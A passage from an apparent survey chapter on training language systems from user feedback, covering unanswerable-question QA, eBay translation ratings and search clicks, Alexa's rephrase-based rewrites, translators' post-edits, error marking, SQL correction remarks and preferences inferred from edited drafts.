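A further experiment compared five systems at the same time, over a total of 5,079 interactions. One system had no separate classifier and treated "no answer" as one more span. By the end, it refused 65% of the unanswerable questions, while the standard version refused 80% of them and also refused slightly fewer of the answerable ones. A system that started from 128 annotated examples raised its approval rate from 26.7% to 55.6% in five rounds, but remained well behind the one that started from 512.

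The best of the five systems was initially trained on the full NewsQA training set, even though news articles differ a lot from Wikipedia and every NewsQA question has an answer. It had therefore never learned to call a question unanswerable, and it could not have learned this from user feedback alone, because the classifier gets no negative reward when a user rejects a span. The researchers had it call a random 10% of questions unanswerable in the first round, so that users could confirm when this was right. This exploration meant that some workers were told an answerable question had no answer.

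Updating in stages also helped. A system trained in a single round on about 800 verdicts on the starting system's responses reached 56.57 F1, compared with 64.34 for four rounds of 200 interactions and 63.13 for eight rounds of 100. The single-round system still refused too rarely. Its log contained few refusals to learn from, whereas the staged systems soon produced refusals for workers to judge. The difference between four and eight rounds is too small to mean much, since systems trained on different samples of 200 verdicts varied by about 3 points after one round.

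Several of these results had already appeared in the 2022 simulations, which showed that a large training set from another domain can be a better start than a few examples from the right one, that systems that start weak remain behind, and that a reasonable system can learn despite a fair number of wrong verdicts. The simulations left out unanswerable questions, which accounted for most of what the real system had to learn. They also used tens of thousands of verdicts, while the experiment with people showed that fewer than two thousand can be worth collecting.

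Even the crowd workers only approximated real users. They were paid for their verdicts, and Gao and colleagues point out that real users may not bother to give one or to check the answer properly. Checking a response of "unanswerable" takes more effort than checking a highlighted span, because the reader has to read the whole passage instead of one sentence to find out whether the system overlooked something.

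### Ratings with written reasons

Users could also explain their ratings. For *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) collected 9,434 ratings with written explanations for answers to questions about Covid-19. Their system retrieved whole passages from public health agencies' websites rather than extracting spans. Crowd workers saw questions that others had written, with the system's top two passages, and rated each passage on a four-point scale. One worker wrote that an answer described some online risks "but not about how to protect against them".

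The researchers used this feedback to train a second model to predict how people would rate a passage. To answer a question, they took the retrieval system's top five passages and added the predicted probability of an "excellent" rating to each one's score. The top passage was then correct for 66.59% of questions, up from 64.75%.

A reranking model trained on the original annotated pairs reached 65.98%, so much of this 1.84-point gain came from adding a second model rather than from the feedback. Combining both kinds of data gave 67.97%, which suggests that the ratings contained information the annotated pairs did not. The ratings also raised the accuracy of a stronger retrieval system, which the workers had not judged, from 67.42% to 69.12%, so a developer who replaces a system can still use its feedback. Results varied by agency, however, and accuracy on questions about the World Health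 Organization's pages fell from 81.19% to 77.05%.

Li and colleagues based these scores on the ratings alone, because a version that generated a written explanation before predicting the rating did slightly worse on the validation data. The explanations did help readers. When crowd workers judged 60 answers without help, they agreed with the original verdict 69% of the time. This rose to 82% with an explanation from the model and 88% with one written by a person. The comparison overstates the benefit of the explanations, because many of them give away the verdict, for instance by starting with a statement that the answer is irrelevant. Without explanations, people often disagreed about how well a passage answered a question, even with the passage in front of them.

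### Answers from the web

On the web, a system has to find the right page before it can find the right passage. Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2019) studied learning from users in this setting in *Learning from On-Line User Feedback in Neural Question Answering on the Web*. Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023), in *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*, describe such feedback as a cheaper source of training data than large annotated datasets. It is also harder to interpret than a verdict on a span from a given passage. If the system finds a page about the wrong bridge and correctly extracts the date of its collapse, a rejection should count against the search, not the extraction. But the user would give the same verdict if the system had found the right page and extracted the wrong date. Gao and colleagues (2022) listed assigning feedback to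 the right stage as a problem for future work.

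## Clicks, searches and rephrased requests as evidence

Most users never judge an answer. Shou, Bo and colleagues (2020) report in *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* that people using a commercial search engine clicked on the feedback links for fewer than one in 100,000 displayed answers, and that complaints outnumbered approvals 17 to 1. But the search engine also recorded every query and click, and developers can try to use this implicit feedback instead.

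The log contains only the user's actions, such as clicks. To draw any conclusion about the quality of the output from an action, the developer must assume what the user was trying to do.

If a shopper who is choosing by title clicks on the Spanish listing for the bean seeds, the click is evidence that the translation was at least understandable. But if the photograph showed the right beans, the shopper might have clicked on the listing with any title. The log would look the same in both cases, but in the second, rewarding the click would make the misplaced "King" more likely.

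A missing click is just as ambiguous. In an example from Shou and colleagues, the search engine shows a passage that gives the normal body temperature of children as about 37 degrees. Someone who asked about children reads the passage and doesn't click, while someone who asked about adults clicks on its source to look for the right figure. A developer who counted clicks as approval would get both cases wrong.

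Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the problem into a formula for chat models, with copying a response as the act:

copy = approval × action

Each term is 0 or 1, so users copy a response only if they approve of it and are also inclined to copy that kind of response. People often copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk. Suppose that 70% of responses of both kinds are good, and that users copy 80% of the good factual answers but only 5% of the good small talk. Then 0.14 / 0.44 = 32% of the uncopied factual answers are good, compared with 0.665 / 0.965 = 69% of the uncopied small talk. The second figure is barely below the initial 70%, so the lack of a copy is almost no evidence that small talk is bad.

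The copy rate alone can't separate the two factors. A rate of 3.5% could mean that users approve of 70% of responses and copy 5% of those, or that they approve of 5% and copy 70% of those. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one network to predict approval from the text of the prompt and response, and another to predict action. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, their reward model explained 52% of the variance in approval, compared with 15% for one that treated every uncopied response as disliked. However, they simulated the copies with the same formula their model uses, in which a copy always means approval. That assumption would not hold for the LinkedIn employees who pasted faulty queries into an editor to repair them.

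### Star ratings on eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues had explicit and implicit feedback on the same task, translating eBay's product titles from English into Spanish. The explicit feedback was about 148,000 star ratings for 69,412 titles. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and the stars. The researchers averaged the ratings for each title, and more than half of the titles had five stars.

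Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again to test whether the customers' ratings were reliable (whether repeated judgments agree) and valid (whether they measure translation quality). The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between their average ratings and the customers' was −0.05. This is partly due to the annotators' low agreement, since ratings that barely agree with each other can't correlate strongly with anything else.

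Three more annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with 2,000 of the customers' ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones, as one would expect if some customers had used a single star to complain about the product or the delivery.

The researchers then trained their general-purpose translation system on the ratings, using the objectives for deterministic logs.

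| Further training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Star ratings as rewards (DPM, reweighted) | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| The same ratings, shuffled among titles | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Star ratings with a reward model (doubly controlled) | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Logged translations with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| All logged translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |

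The real ratings were no more useful than shuffled ones. The same method had gained nearly two BLEU points on product titles with simulated scores, so the method was not at fault. Adding a reward model left BLEU unchanged and made TER much worse. The reward model predicted that customers would have preferred the new translations to the old, but it greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

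The last three rows use the logged translations as references, and their large gain doesn't depend on the star ratings. The translations came from eBay's production system, so the new system was learning from one with more exposure to product titles.

### Searches on eBay

The implicit feedback came from clicks on eBay search results. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, searches the English listings and translates the titles of the matching products into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query and the title in both languages. To limit the effect of search errors, the researchers dropped entries in which the query was the same in both languages, and those in which more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 entries, or 15% of the original log.

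They used the click to connect a product with the shopper's own words, not as a rating. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "bloqueo" and "cerradura". Both words can be right in other contexts, but this shopper calls the product a "candado". If people click on what they were looking for, the product is probably a candado, and its title should contain that word. This inference can hold even if the translation is bad and the shopper clicked only because of the photograph. The photograph even helps, since it lets the shopper check that it is the right product.

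Query recall is the fraction of the query's words that occur in the translated title. In this example it is 0.5, because the title contains "bicicleta" but not "candado". The formula in the paper divides by the length of the title, but the worked example divides by the number of words in the query. For training, the researchers gave each word in a sampled translation a reward of 1 if it matched a query word, allowing for small differences in spelling, and 0 if not. They combined these rewards with supervised training on the logged translations, because the system would otherwise have learned to produce only query words.

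| Training on the search log | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Logged translations that contain every query word | 34.17 | 47.72 | – |
| All logged translations | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| All logged translations, with rewards for query words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

BLEU rose by 6.14 points, of which 6.01 came from imitating the production system and only 0.13 from the shoppers' words. Their effect is easier to see in the other two columns, where query recall rose by 4.91 points and TER improved by 1.03. Training rewarded query words directly, so the better recall mainly shows that the method worked as intended. The change in TER is better evidence of quality, because TER compares the output with human translations that were not used in training. Recall also ended above the logged translations' 65.33, so the system had learned something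 from shoppers that it could not have learned by imitation alone.

The improvement is limited to the kinds of words people search for. After training with the query rewards, the system translated the "attachment" of a power drill as "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. It also learned to call make-up brushes "brochas", as shoppers do. But in the same title it translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation, while the production system had correctly used "base".

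### Web answers that need no click

Developers of web search have long used clicks to judge which pages are relevant, partly by comparing the results within a ranked list. Clicks work less well for question answering, where the search engine displays a single extracted passage and the reader may get the answer without clicking. To measure the difference, Shou and colleagues drew 18,000 pairs of a question and a passage from six months of logs. Users had seen each pair about 50 times, and three crowd workers judged whether the passage was relevant.

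For more than two thirds of the relevant passages, none of these users had clicked on the source. Clicks were also a poor sign of success, often because the passage answered only part of the question. Whatever click-rate threshold the researchers set, at least 23% of the passages above it were irrelevant. Counting only clicks after which the user stayed on the page for 5, 15 or 25 seconds didn't help.

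They then trained a classifier on 14 measures of behaviour, including clicks on other results, new queries and time spent on the results page. A simple decision tree trained on the same measures produced rules that make sense as inferences about what users wanted:

| What users do | Passage | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the results page for a long time and click on nothing | Relevant | They read the passage and were satisfied |
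| Click on the passage's source and nothing else, after a long time | Relevant | The display cut the passage short |
| Rarely click on the source but often on other results | Irrelevant | They looked for the answer elsewhere |
| Click on no results but often on related searches | Irrelevant | They changed the question |

The best classifier labelled 68% of the pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the click rate. Labels this noisy can't replace human judgments, so the researchers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, first on four million pairs from the log that the classifier had labelled, and then on the human labels. The scores below are AUC, the percentage of cases in which the system ranks a random relevant passage above a random irrelevant one, so guessing would score 50.

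| Human labels | No behavioural data | Labels from click rate | Labels from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| 30,000 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 81.0 |

Training on the classifier's labels and 5,000 human judgments gave better results than training on 30,000 human judgments alone. Labels from the click rate helped BERT less and didn't help an older type of network. Using more than four million pairs brought little further benefit. The classifier had learned from English searches, but it also worked unchanged in French and German, raising AUC by roughly 3 to 5 points. This is useful for a company that can't afford a large set of human labels in every language. However, the method depends on many people asking the same question, because a single visit is too ambiguous to label.

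Chat models produce fewer clicks, because users seldom follow the links in an answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied reading behaviour instead, recording the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers who questioned chat models about topics of their choice. When the workers compared two responses, a model given only the text predicted their preference correctly 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding data on how far and how long they had read raised this to 64%, since people tend to finish responses they like. Mouse data was most informative for long responses, which the workers had to scroll.

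Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned eight small language models on predicted preferences. An LLM judge's scores, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.35 with predictions that used mouse movements and by 0.12 with predictions from text alone. Training on the preferences that the workers had stated raised scores by 0.11. Unlike the other two methods, it could not give more weight to clearer preferences, which may explain part of the difference. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate what they read, so their behaviour was probably more informative than that of someone skimming an answer on a phone.

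When a service has a practical purpose, developers can check clicks against actions more closely tied to that purpose. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a month-long randomised experiment on a property-search assistant, with more than 200,000 recommendations. Reordering the properties with an LLM increased clicks and also raised scheduled visits by 4.8%. A scheduled visit is better evidence that someone wants a property, since people may click just because the photograph is attractive.

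### Rephrased voice requests

When a voice assistant gets a request wrong, many people try again in other words. A successful second attempt suggests what the assistant should have done the first time, which makes it more useful than a click. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learns from these second attempts. In one example, Alexa transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist. Some users then say "play imagine dragons" more clearly, and the system learns to replace the first request with the second.

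It starts by grouping requests into sessions, in which the same customer speaks to the same device with gaps of no more than 45 seconds. A session ends in failure if the user says "stop" or gives up after an error message, and otherwise in success. From three months of sessions, the system estimates how often each request leads to each other request, to success or to failure. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. The score of a possible rewrite t for a request s is

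score(t) = P(success | t) × Σ P(s leads to t in n steps)

where the sum runs over all numbers of steps n.

Suppose 100 people say "play maj and dragons". Thirty of them then say "play imagine dragons". Another twenty try "play the dragons", which fails, and ten of these then say "play imagine dragons". Ten people ask for pop music instead, and the rest give up. The chance of getting from the first request to "play imagine dragons" is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If that request succeeds 90% of the time, its score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Pop music succeeds 95% of the time but scores only 0.095, because few people ask for it. The original request never succeeds, so "play imagine dragons" becomes its rewrite.

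Alexa makes the substitution without asking the user, and Amazon updates the list of rewrites every day. Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites correct. In a live test, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the release, rewrites that made success significantly more likely outnumbered those that made it less likely by 11.8 to 1. Both live results depend on a model that infers failure from users' words and Alexa's responses, so the annotators' judgments are an important independent check.

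Some rewrites were wrong because users had changed their minds. For example, the system learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for "carter four". The first request had probably failed for a while, and people had settled for a similar album, which looks the same in the log as correcting a mistake.

Rephrased requests can also be used to retrain the semantic parser, which rewriting leaves unchanged. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) did this with Alexa's parser, which turns each request into a subject area, an intention and details such as a song title. They assumed that if a request fails and its rephrasing succeeds, the parser's interpretation of the rephrasing is also right for the original request. For example, one user asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there were no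 missions near Long Beach. The user then asked about the weather in San Diego and got a forecast, which is evidence that the first question was also about the weather.

The parser is responsible for only some of the failures. Alexa may also have misheard the request, or understood it and had nothing suitable to offer. Annotators attributed 14.3% of a sample of failures to the parser. Park and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict failure from the information that the parser uses, and kept the failures that it predicted with confidence. The parser was responsible for 39.0% of these. This partly solves the problem of assigning feedback to the right stage, though most of the remaining failures still had other causes. A second model, trained on more than eight million pairs of a failed request and its successful rephrasing, then chose a new interpretation for each failure, even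 when nobody had rephrased the request.

The new parser agreed with the old one on more than 99% of requests. Annotators compared 2,000 requests on which the two differed and preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196. In most of the others they saw no difference. A live test favoured the new parser much more strongly. Where the parsers differed, the share of failed requests, inferred from users' behaviour, fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. This test covered only about 20 kinds of request, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Users and annotators may also have cared about different things.

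A voice request usually has one clear purpose, so it is fairly easy to tell whether the second attempt worked. This is harder in open-ended chat, where Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results from training on users' follow-up messages (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

Successful rewrites also change the log from which the system learns later rewrites. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which is often a mishearing of "play team". Once Alexa rewrites it as "play team by lorde", sessions that begin with "play theme" go well. If the system credits this success to the original request, it drops the rewrite as unnecessary. The failures then return, users rephrase their requests again, and the system relearns the rewrite.

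Treating every rewrite as the user's own words causes the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly rewrites "play la da dee" as "play lady", users have to rephrase, and a request that used to work begins to look faulty. The 2022 system therefore keeps rewrites separate from what users said. It compares sessions in which Alexa rewrote a request with sessions in which it left the same request unchanged, and estimates the probability that rewriting works better. The higher this probability, the more weight the rewrite gets in the Markov chain. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, this reduced failures by 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) compared with the earlier method. The comparison needs many sessions, so it is less reliable for rare requests.

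## Corrections, edits and marked errors

Alexa has to infer from a second request what was wrong with its response to the first. Users can also mark an error, describe it or fix it. In one experiment, a system translated "It was a thick forest" into German as "Es war ein dicker Wald". German uses "dick" for a thick book but "dicht" for a thick forest. Marking "dicker" as wrong shows where the error is. Noting that the word should mean "dense" also shows what the right word must express. Changing it to "dichter" gives the system a complete translation to learn from.

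More informative feedback usually takes more effort and skill. For example, it is easier to recognise a bad German translation than to write a good one. But people who need a text for their own purposes may edit it anyway, so their corrections cost the developer almost nothing.

### Translators' edits

Professional translators often start from a machine translation and correct it, which they call post-editing. Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie (2014), in *Learning from Post-Editing*, describe a statistical system that learns from each edited sentence before it translates the next. It makes three updates:

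1. It adjusts the weights of its components, in favour of a highly ranked candidate translation that resembles the edited version and against a highly ranked one that does not.
2. It adds the phrase pairs in the edited sentence to its translation table.
3. It adds the edited sentence to its language model, the component that estimates how natural a string of words is in the target language.

After the second update, the estimated probability of translating phrase f as e is

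p(e|f) = (C_train + C_edits) / (N_train + N_edits)

where N counts the occurrences of f and C counts those with the translation e. If 5 of 20 occurrences in the training sample have a certain translation, its probability is 0.25. After two edits that use it, the probability is 7/22, or 0.32. For a phrase that the training data lack, a single edit is enough to supply a translation. The original system left "Zona Cero" in Spanish, for example, while the adaptive one wrote "Ground Zero".

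The main experiments used reference translations in place of the edits. With all three updates, BLEU rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points on news and by 0.8 to 2.5 on TED talks, which differed more from the training data. On one set of Spanish talks, the three updates together added 2.5 points, while the new phrase pairs alone added 1.5, the language model update alone 0.3 and the weight update alone 0.4. The updates work better together because the system can give its phrase table and language model more weight as they improve.

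Denkowski and colleagues also tested on 1,832 news sentences for which people had edited the output of a similar system. The gain was 1.3 points (43.0 to 44.3) when these edits were used as references and 0.6 points (23.3 to 23.9) when independent translations were used. Scores against the edits are much higher because the editors had kept a lot of the machine's wording.

A neural system has no phrase table to extend. The developer instead treats the edited translation y* as a reference and takes a gradient step after each sentence:

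θ ← θ + α ∇log p(y*|x)

Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned neural systems on a stream of edits and found significant improvements over unchanged systems for two language pairs.

*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) tested whether such learning helps the people doing the editing. Twenty-nine translation students corrected German translations of patent titles and abstracts. Nearly every document went to two students, one using a system that learned from each edit and the other using a system that stayed the same.

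| Measure | Unchanged system | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|
| TER between output and the student's edit | 35.5 | −5.0 |
| Keystrokes and clicks | 73 | −12 |
| Student's rating of the output, out of 100 | 44 | +6 |
| TER between output and the published translation | 56.3 | −1.0 |
| Editing time per character, in milliseconds | 812 | −30 (not significant) |

The students typed less but did not clearly finish sooner, perhaps because reading and thinking took much of the time. Practice reduced editing time far more, by 236 milliseconds per character between the first and fifth days. The output also moved much closer to the students' edits than to the published translations, so some of the saving may have come from adopting each student's preferred wording.

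Frequent updates can also make a system worse on other text. *Online Learning over Time in Adaptive Neural Machine Translation* finds that cautious updates keep a system stable but adapt it less to users' corrections, and suggests combining them with periodic training on larger batches. Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation*, instead train a second model to correct the translation system's output, which a developer can do without access to the system itself.

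### Marking errors instead of fixing them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared marking errors with editing translations. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on German translations of TED talks. Each marked the errors in 100 sentences, edited another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of a further 100. Compared with marking, editing took about five times as long per sentence and twenty times as many keystrokes and clicks per character.

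To train on the marks, the researchers weighted each word of the system's own translation ŷ:

L = Σ δ_t log p(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_1 … ŷ_t−1)

The weight δ_t is 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. Suppose that after "Es war ein" the system gives "dicker" a probability of 0.6, "dichter" 0.3 and "großer" (big) 0.1. A mark and an edit then change the logits as follows, before multiplying by the learning rate:

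| Feedback | "dicker" | "dichter" | "großer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking "dicker" | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Changing it to "dichter" | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

The mark lowers the wrong word's probability and raises that of every alternative in proportion to its current value, so it helps most when the right word is already a close second. An earlier scheme gave marked words a weight of 0, so the system would learn nothing at this position, just as Lawrence and Riezler's map parser learned nothing from the rejected "south". The developer has to keep the negative weight from lowering the probability of marked words without limit, as with negative rewards in a log.

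The researchers trained a general-purpose system on about 1,000 sentences with each kind of feedback:

| Training | TER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| Edits | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the edits | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| Marks, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 |

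Marks did as well as edits on both measures. Collecting all the marks took about as long as collecting a fifth of the edits, so marks achieved this with less annotation time. In a small human evaluation, raters preferred the new translation to the original in 43% of cases after training on marks and 49% after training on edits. They preferred the original in 36% and 35% of cases respectively, so both systems made many sentences worse.

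It is less clear whether the location of the errors mattered. Random marks produced 0.5 of the 1.2 points of TER improvement, and replacing the marks with a single weight per sentence reduced the improvement by only 0.2 points. The printed formula for this weight gives the share of words marked as wrong, which would favour the worst translations. Either the formula contains a mistake or the weights hardly mattered. As with eBay's star ratings, a comparison with training on the same translations without feedback would have helped.

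Marks were also less consistent than edits. The researchers measured agreement on the share of each sentence that needed changing, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for edits. When the same person saw a sentence again, it was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for edits. Marks cannot show that a word is missing, and participants wanted a way to flag missing words and wrong word order. When they had a choice, they marked 62% of sentences, though six of the ten said they generally preferred editing.

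### Describing what is wrong with a query

Most database users can't edit SQL, but they can say what they meant. Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2018), in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, give the example "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". To learn from this remark, a system has to interpret it, which is itself a parsing problem. They therefore train two parsers together. The question parser sees only the question u. The feedback parser also sees the remark f, and the method uses the original query ŷ to rule out the interpretation that the user has just rejected. Their joint estimate of the intended query y is

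P(y | u, f, ŷ) ∝ P_question(y | u) × P_feedback(y | u, f, ŷ)

Suppose a user asks how many places Brad worked at before 10 September. The system offers to list Brad's jobs before that date, and the user tells it to count them instead.

| Possible query | Question parser | Feedback parser | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| List jobs before the date | 0.6 | 0.1 | Ruled out |
| Count jobs before the date | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
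| Count jobs after the date | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Both parsers then train on the second query as if it were the correct answer. There are too many possible queries to list, so the method samples them from the feedback parser. It accepts or rejects each one by comparing its probability under the question parser with that of the current candidate, then keeps the accepted query whose probabilities under the two parsers have the highest product. The two parsers could also learn to agree by ignoring the remarks, so the researchers first trained both on 300 annotated questions.

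Crowd workers wrote the remarks about searches of emails and biographies. On 1,285 new questions, the method outperformed versions that ignored the remarks, and its lead grew as the number of training questions with remarks rose from 300 to 1,700. Using only the fact that the original query was wrong helped much less, so most of the benefit came from what people wrote. A parser trained on its own predictions got worse once the questions with predicted queries greatly outnumbered the annotated ones. All versions, including those that did not use the remarks, found the right query for more than 80% of the questions used in training. The remarks were most useful for difficult questions, where people often had several things to correct.

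A system can also use a remark to repair the query immediately. For *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) collected 9,314 question-remark pairs, counting paraphrased remarks. The remarks came from crowd workers who knew no SQL but saw a step-by-step explanation of each faulty query. When a query for the names of locations returned their addresses, one worker wrote, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations".

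Such remarks took an average of six minutes each, including time to study an unfamiliar database, compared with 16 seconds to fill in a form of yes/no statements in Lawrence and Riezler's experiment. People who know their own database would probably be faster. The workers recognised 96.4% of the correct queries as correct, so the explanations gave them a reasonable basis for judging.

The best model in Elgohary and colleagues' experiments corrected 25.2% of the faulty queries, and 5.6% when the researchers shuffled the remarks among the questions. They reported human accuracy as 81.5%, but this is the share of sampled remarks that fully described the correction. Nobody measured how well people could correct the queries using the remarks.

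*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) raised the figure to 41.2% by having the model write a list of changes instead of a whole new query. For the locations, the list would be "remove address" and "add location name" in the SELECT clause, and a program would apply it. This suits users' remarks, which usually mention only what should change. The model also trained on 50,000 artificial examples, which the researchers made by introducing errors into correct queries and filling in templates such as "you should find … instead". Without any remark, the model still corrected 19.8%, so about half of its success depended on what users wrote. It could correct these because parsers make recurring mistakes that a second model can learn to spot.

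The researchers then applied the same model to the errors of stronger parsers:

| Parser | Accuracy alone | Faulty queries corrected | Accuracy with one remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.1% | 61.6% |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 66.6% |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 71.1% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 74.0% |

Better parsers make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to correct. The incorrect queries needed about as many changes as before but were more complex, and Elgohary and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble finding the faulty part.

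In *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021), users edit the explanation, which consists of simple questions in ordinary language. About 37% of these questions needed replacing and 1% needed deleting, while users had to insert another 23% that the parser had left out. The parser was deliberately weak, but these omissions show a limit of marks and yes/no statements, which apply only to what the system has produced.

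None of these correction experiments retrained the original parser. A developer could add corrected queries to the parser's training data, but the user would first have to approve them, because most of the model's attempts at correction failed.

### Learning preferences from edited drafts

People edit emails and summaries for style as well as accuracy. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits to learn a user's preferences without retraining the language model. After a substantial edit, the model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". The system stores this description with a numerical representation of the task. For the next task, it retrieves the descriptions from the five most similar past tasks, has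 the model merge them, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user changes little or nothing, the system stores the preference it just used.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4 as a simulated user. It received a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles or an informal tone for emails to friends, and edited any draft that did not match it. The table shows how many tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced in total over 200 tasks.

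| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all tasks | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past edits from similar tasks in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Inferred preferences from similar tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Learning a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, because a style that suits one kind of document can be wrong for another. Inferred preferences reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails, but the true preferences reduced it much more. In a small test, three people edited drafts to fit assigned preferences. They left 60% of the drafts based on inferred preferences unchanged, compared with 77% of those based on the true ones. The test included no drafts from a system without learning, and people's own preferences are probably less consistent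 than assigned ones.

More recent assistants, such as FD-NL2SQL and OpenAI's data agent, also store users' corrections. Such systems should apply a correction to everyone if it fixes an error that affects every user, such as a missing filter, but should apply a personal preference, such as one for bullet points, only to the user who expressed it.

### When the edited text is not the right answer

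Training on edits usually treats the final text as a correct answer, so the system also trains on any of its own mistakes that the editor leaves in. In Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment, editors left in some serious errors. When the system changed the name of the software "cadnano" to "Caboano", the editor kept the wrong name. An editor also kept the masculine German form for "artist" although the speaker was a woman, because the sentence alone didn't show this. Users who know the context would avoid the second error, but anyone can overlook a misspelt name in a fluent sentence.

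Editors also change things that were already right. One corrected "dicker" in the forest sentence but also replaced the good "Es war" ("It was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". Participants left 26% of sentences untouched when the task was to mark errors but only 0.3% when it was to edit, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Training on unnecessary changes may do little harm if the new wording is also good, but counting edits as errors would make the system look worse than it is. Paid editors may feel they have to change something, while a user in a hurry is more likely to leave a clumsy sentence alone.

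People may also give up before they have fixed everything. In a sample of 200 remarks about SQL queries, Elgohary and colleagues found that 13.5% described only part of the correction and another 5% merely rephrased the question. Most of these concerned queries with many errors, so the worst outputs are the most likely to receive incomplete corrections. The same may be true of edited drafts. If someone improves the first paragraph of an email, then gives up and telephones instead, the log contains an edited text whose remaining paragraphs nobody has approved. The developer could wait for evidence that the user sent the email, or give the words the user changed more weight in training than the unchanged ones.

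## Feedback in the user's next message

Few people who use a chat model edit its replies or mark the errors in them. They write another message, and that message often contains a judgment of the last reply. Someone who asks when the Tay Bridge collapsed and gets the answer "June 1878" might write back that this is when it opened. The correction takes no extra effort, because the user has to write something to get the right date. (Some chat services also collect emoji reactions, which are more like star ratings.)

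The user's next message can give explicit feedback, such as "That's wrong", or implicit feedback, such as a rephrased question. Some researchers who study chat models call both kinds implicit.

### Five classes of follow-up

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort this feedback into five classes. For the Tay Bridge, they might look like this:

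| Class | Possible response to "June 1878" | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "On what date did the Tay Bridge fall down?" | The reply probably missed the point |
| Error with correction | "No, it fell in a storm in 1879" | The reply is wrong, and part of the right answer |
| Error without correction | "That's wrong" | The reply is wrong |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Is that not the opening?" | The user doubts the reply or misses something in it |
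| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The user is satisfied, perhaps mistakenly |

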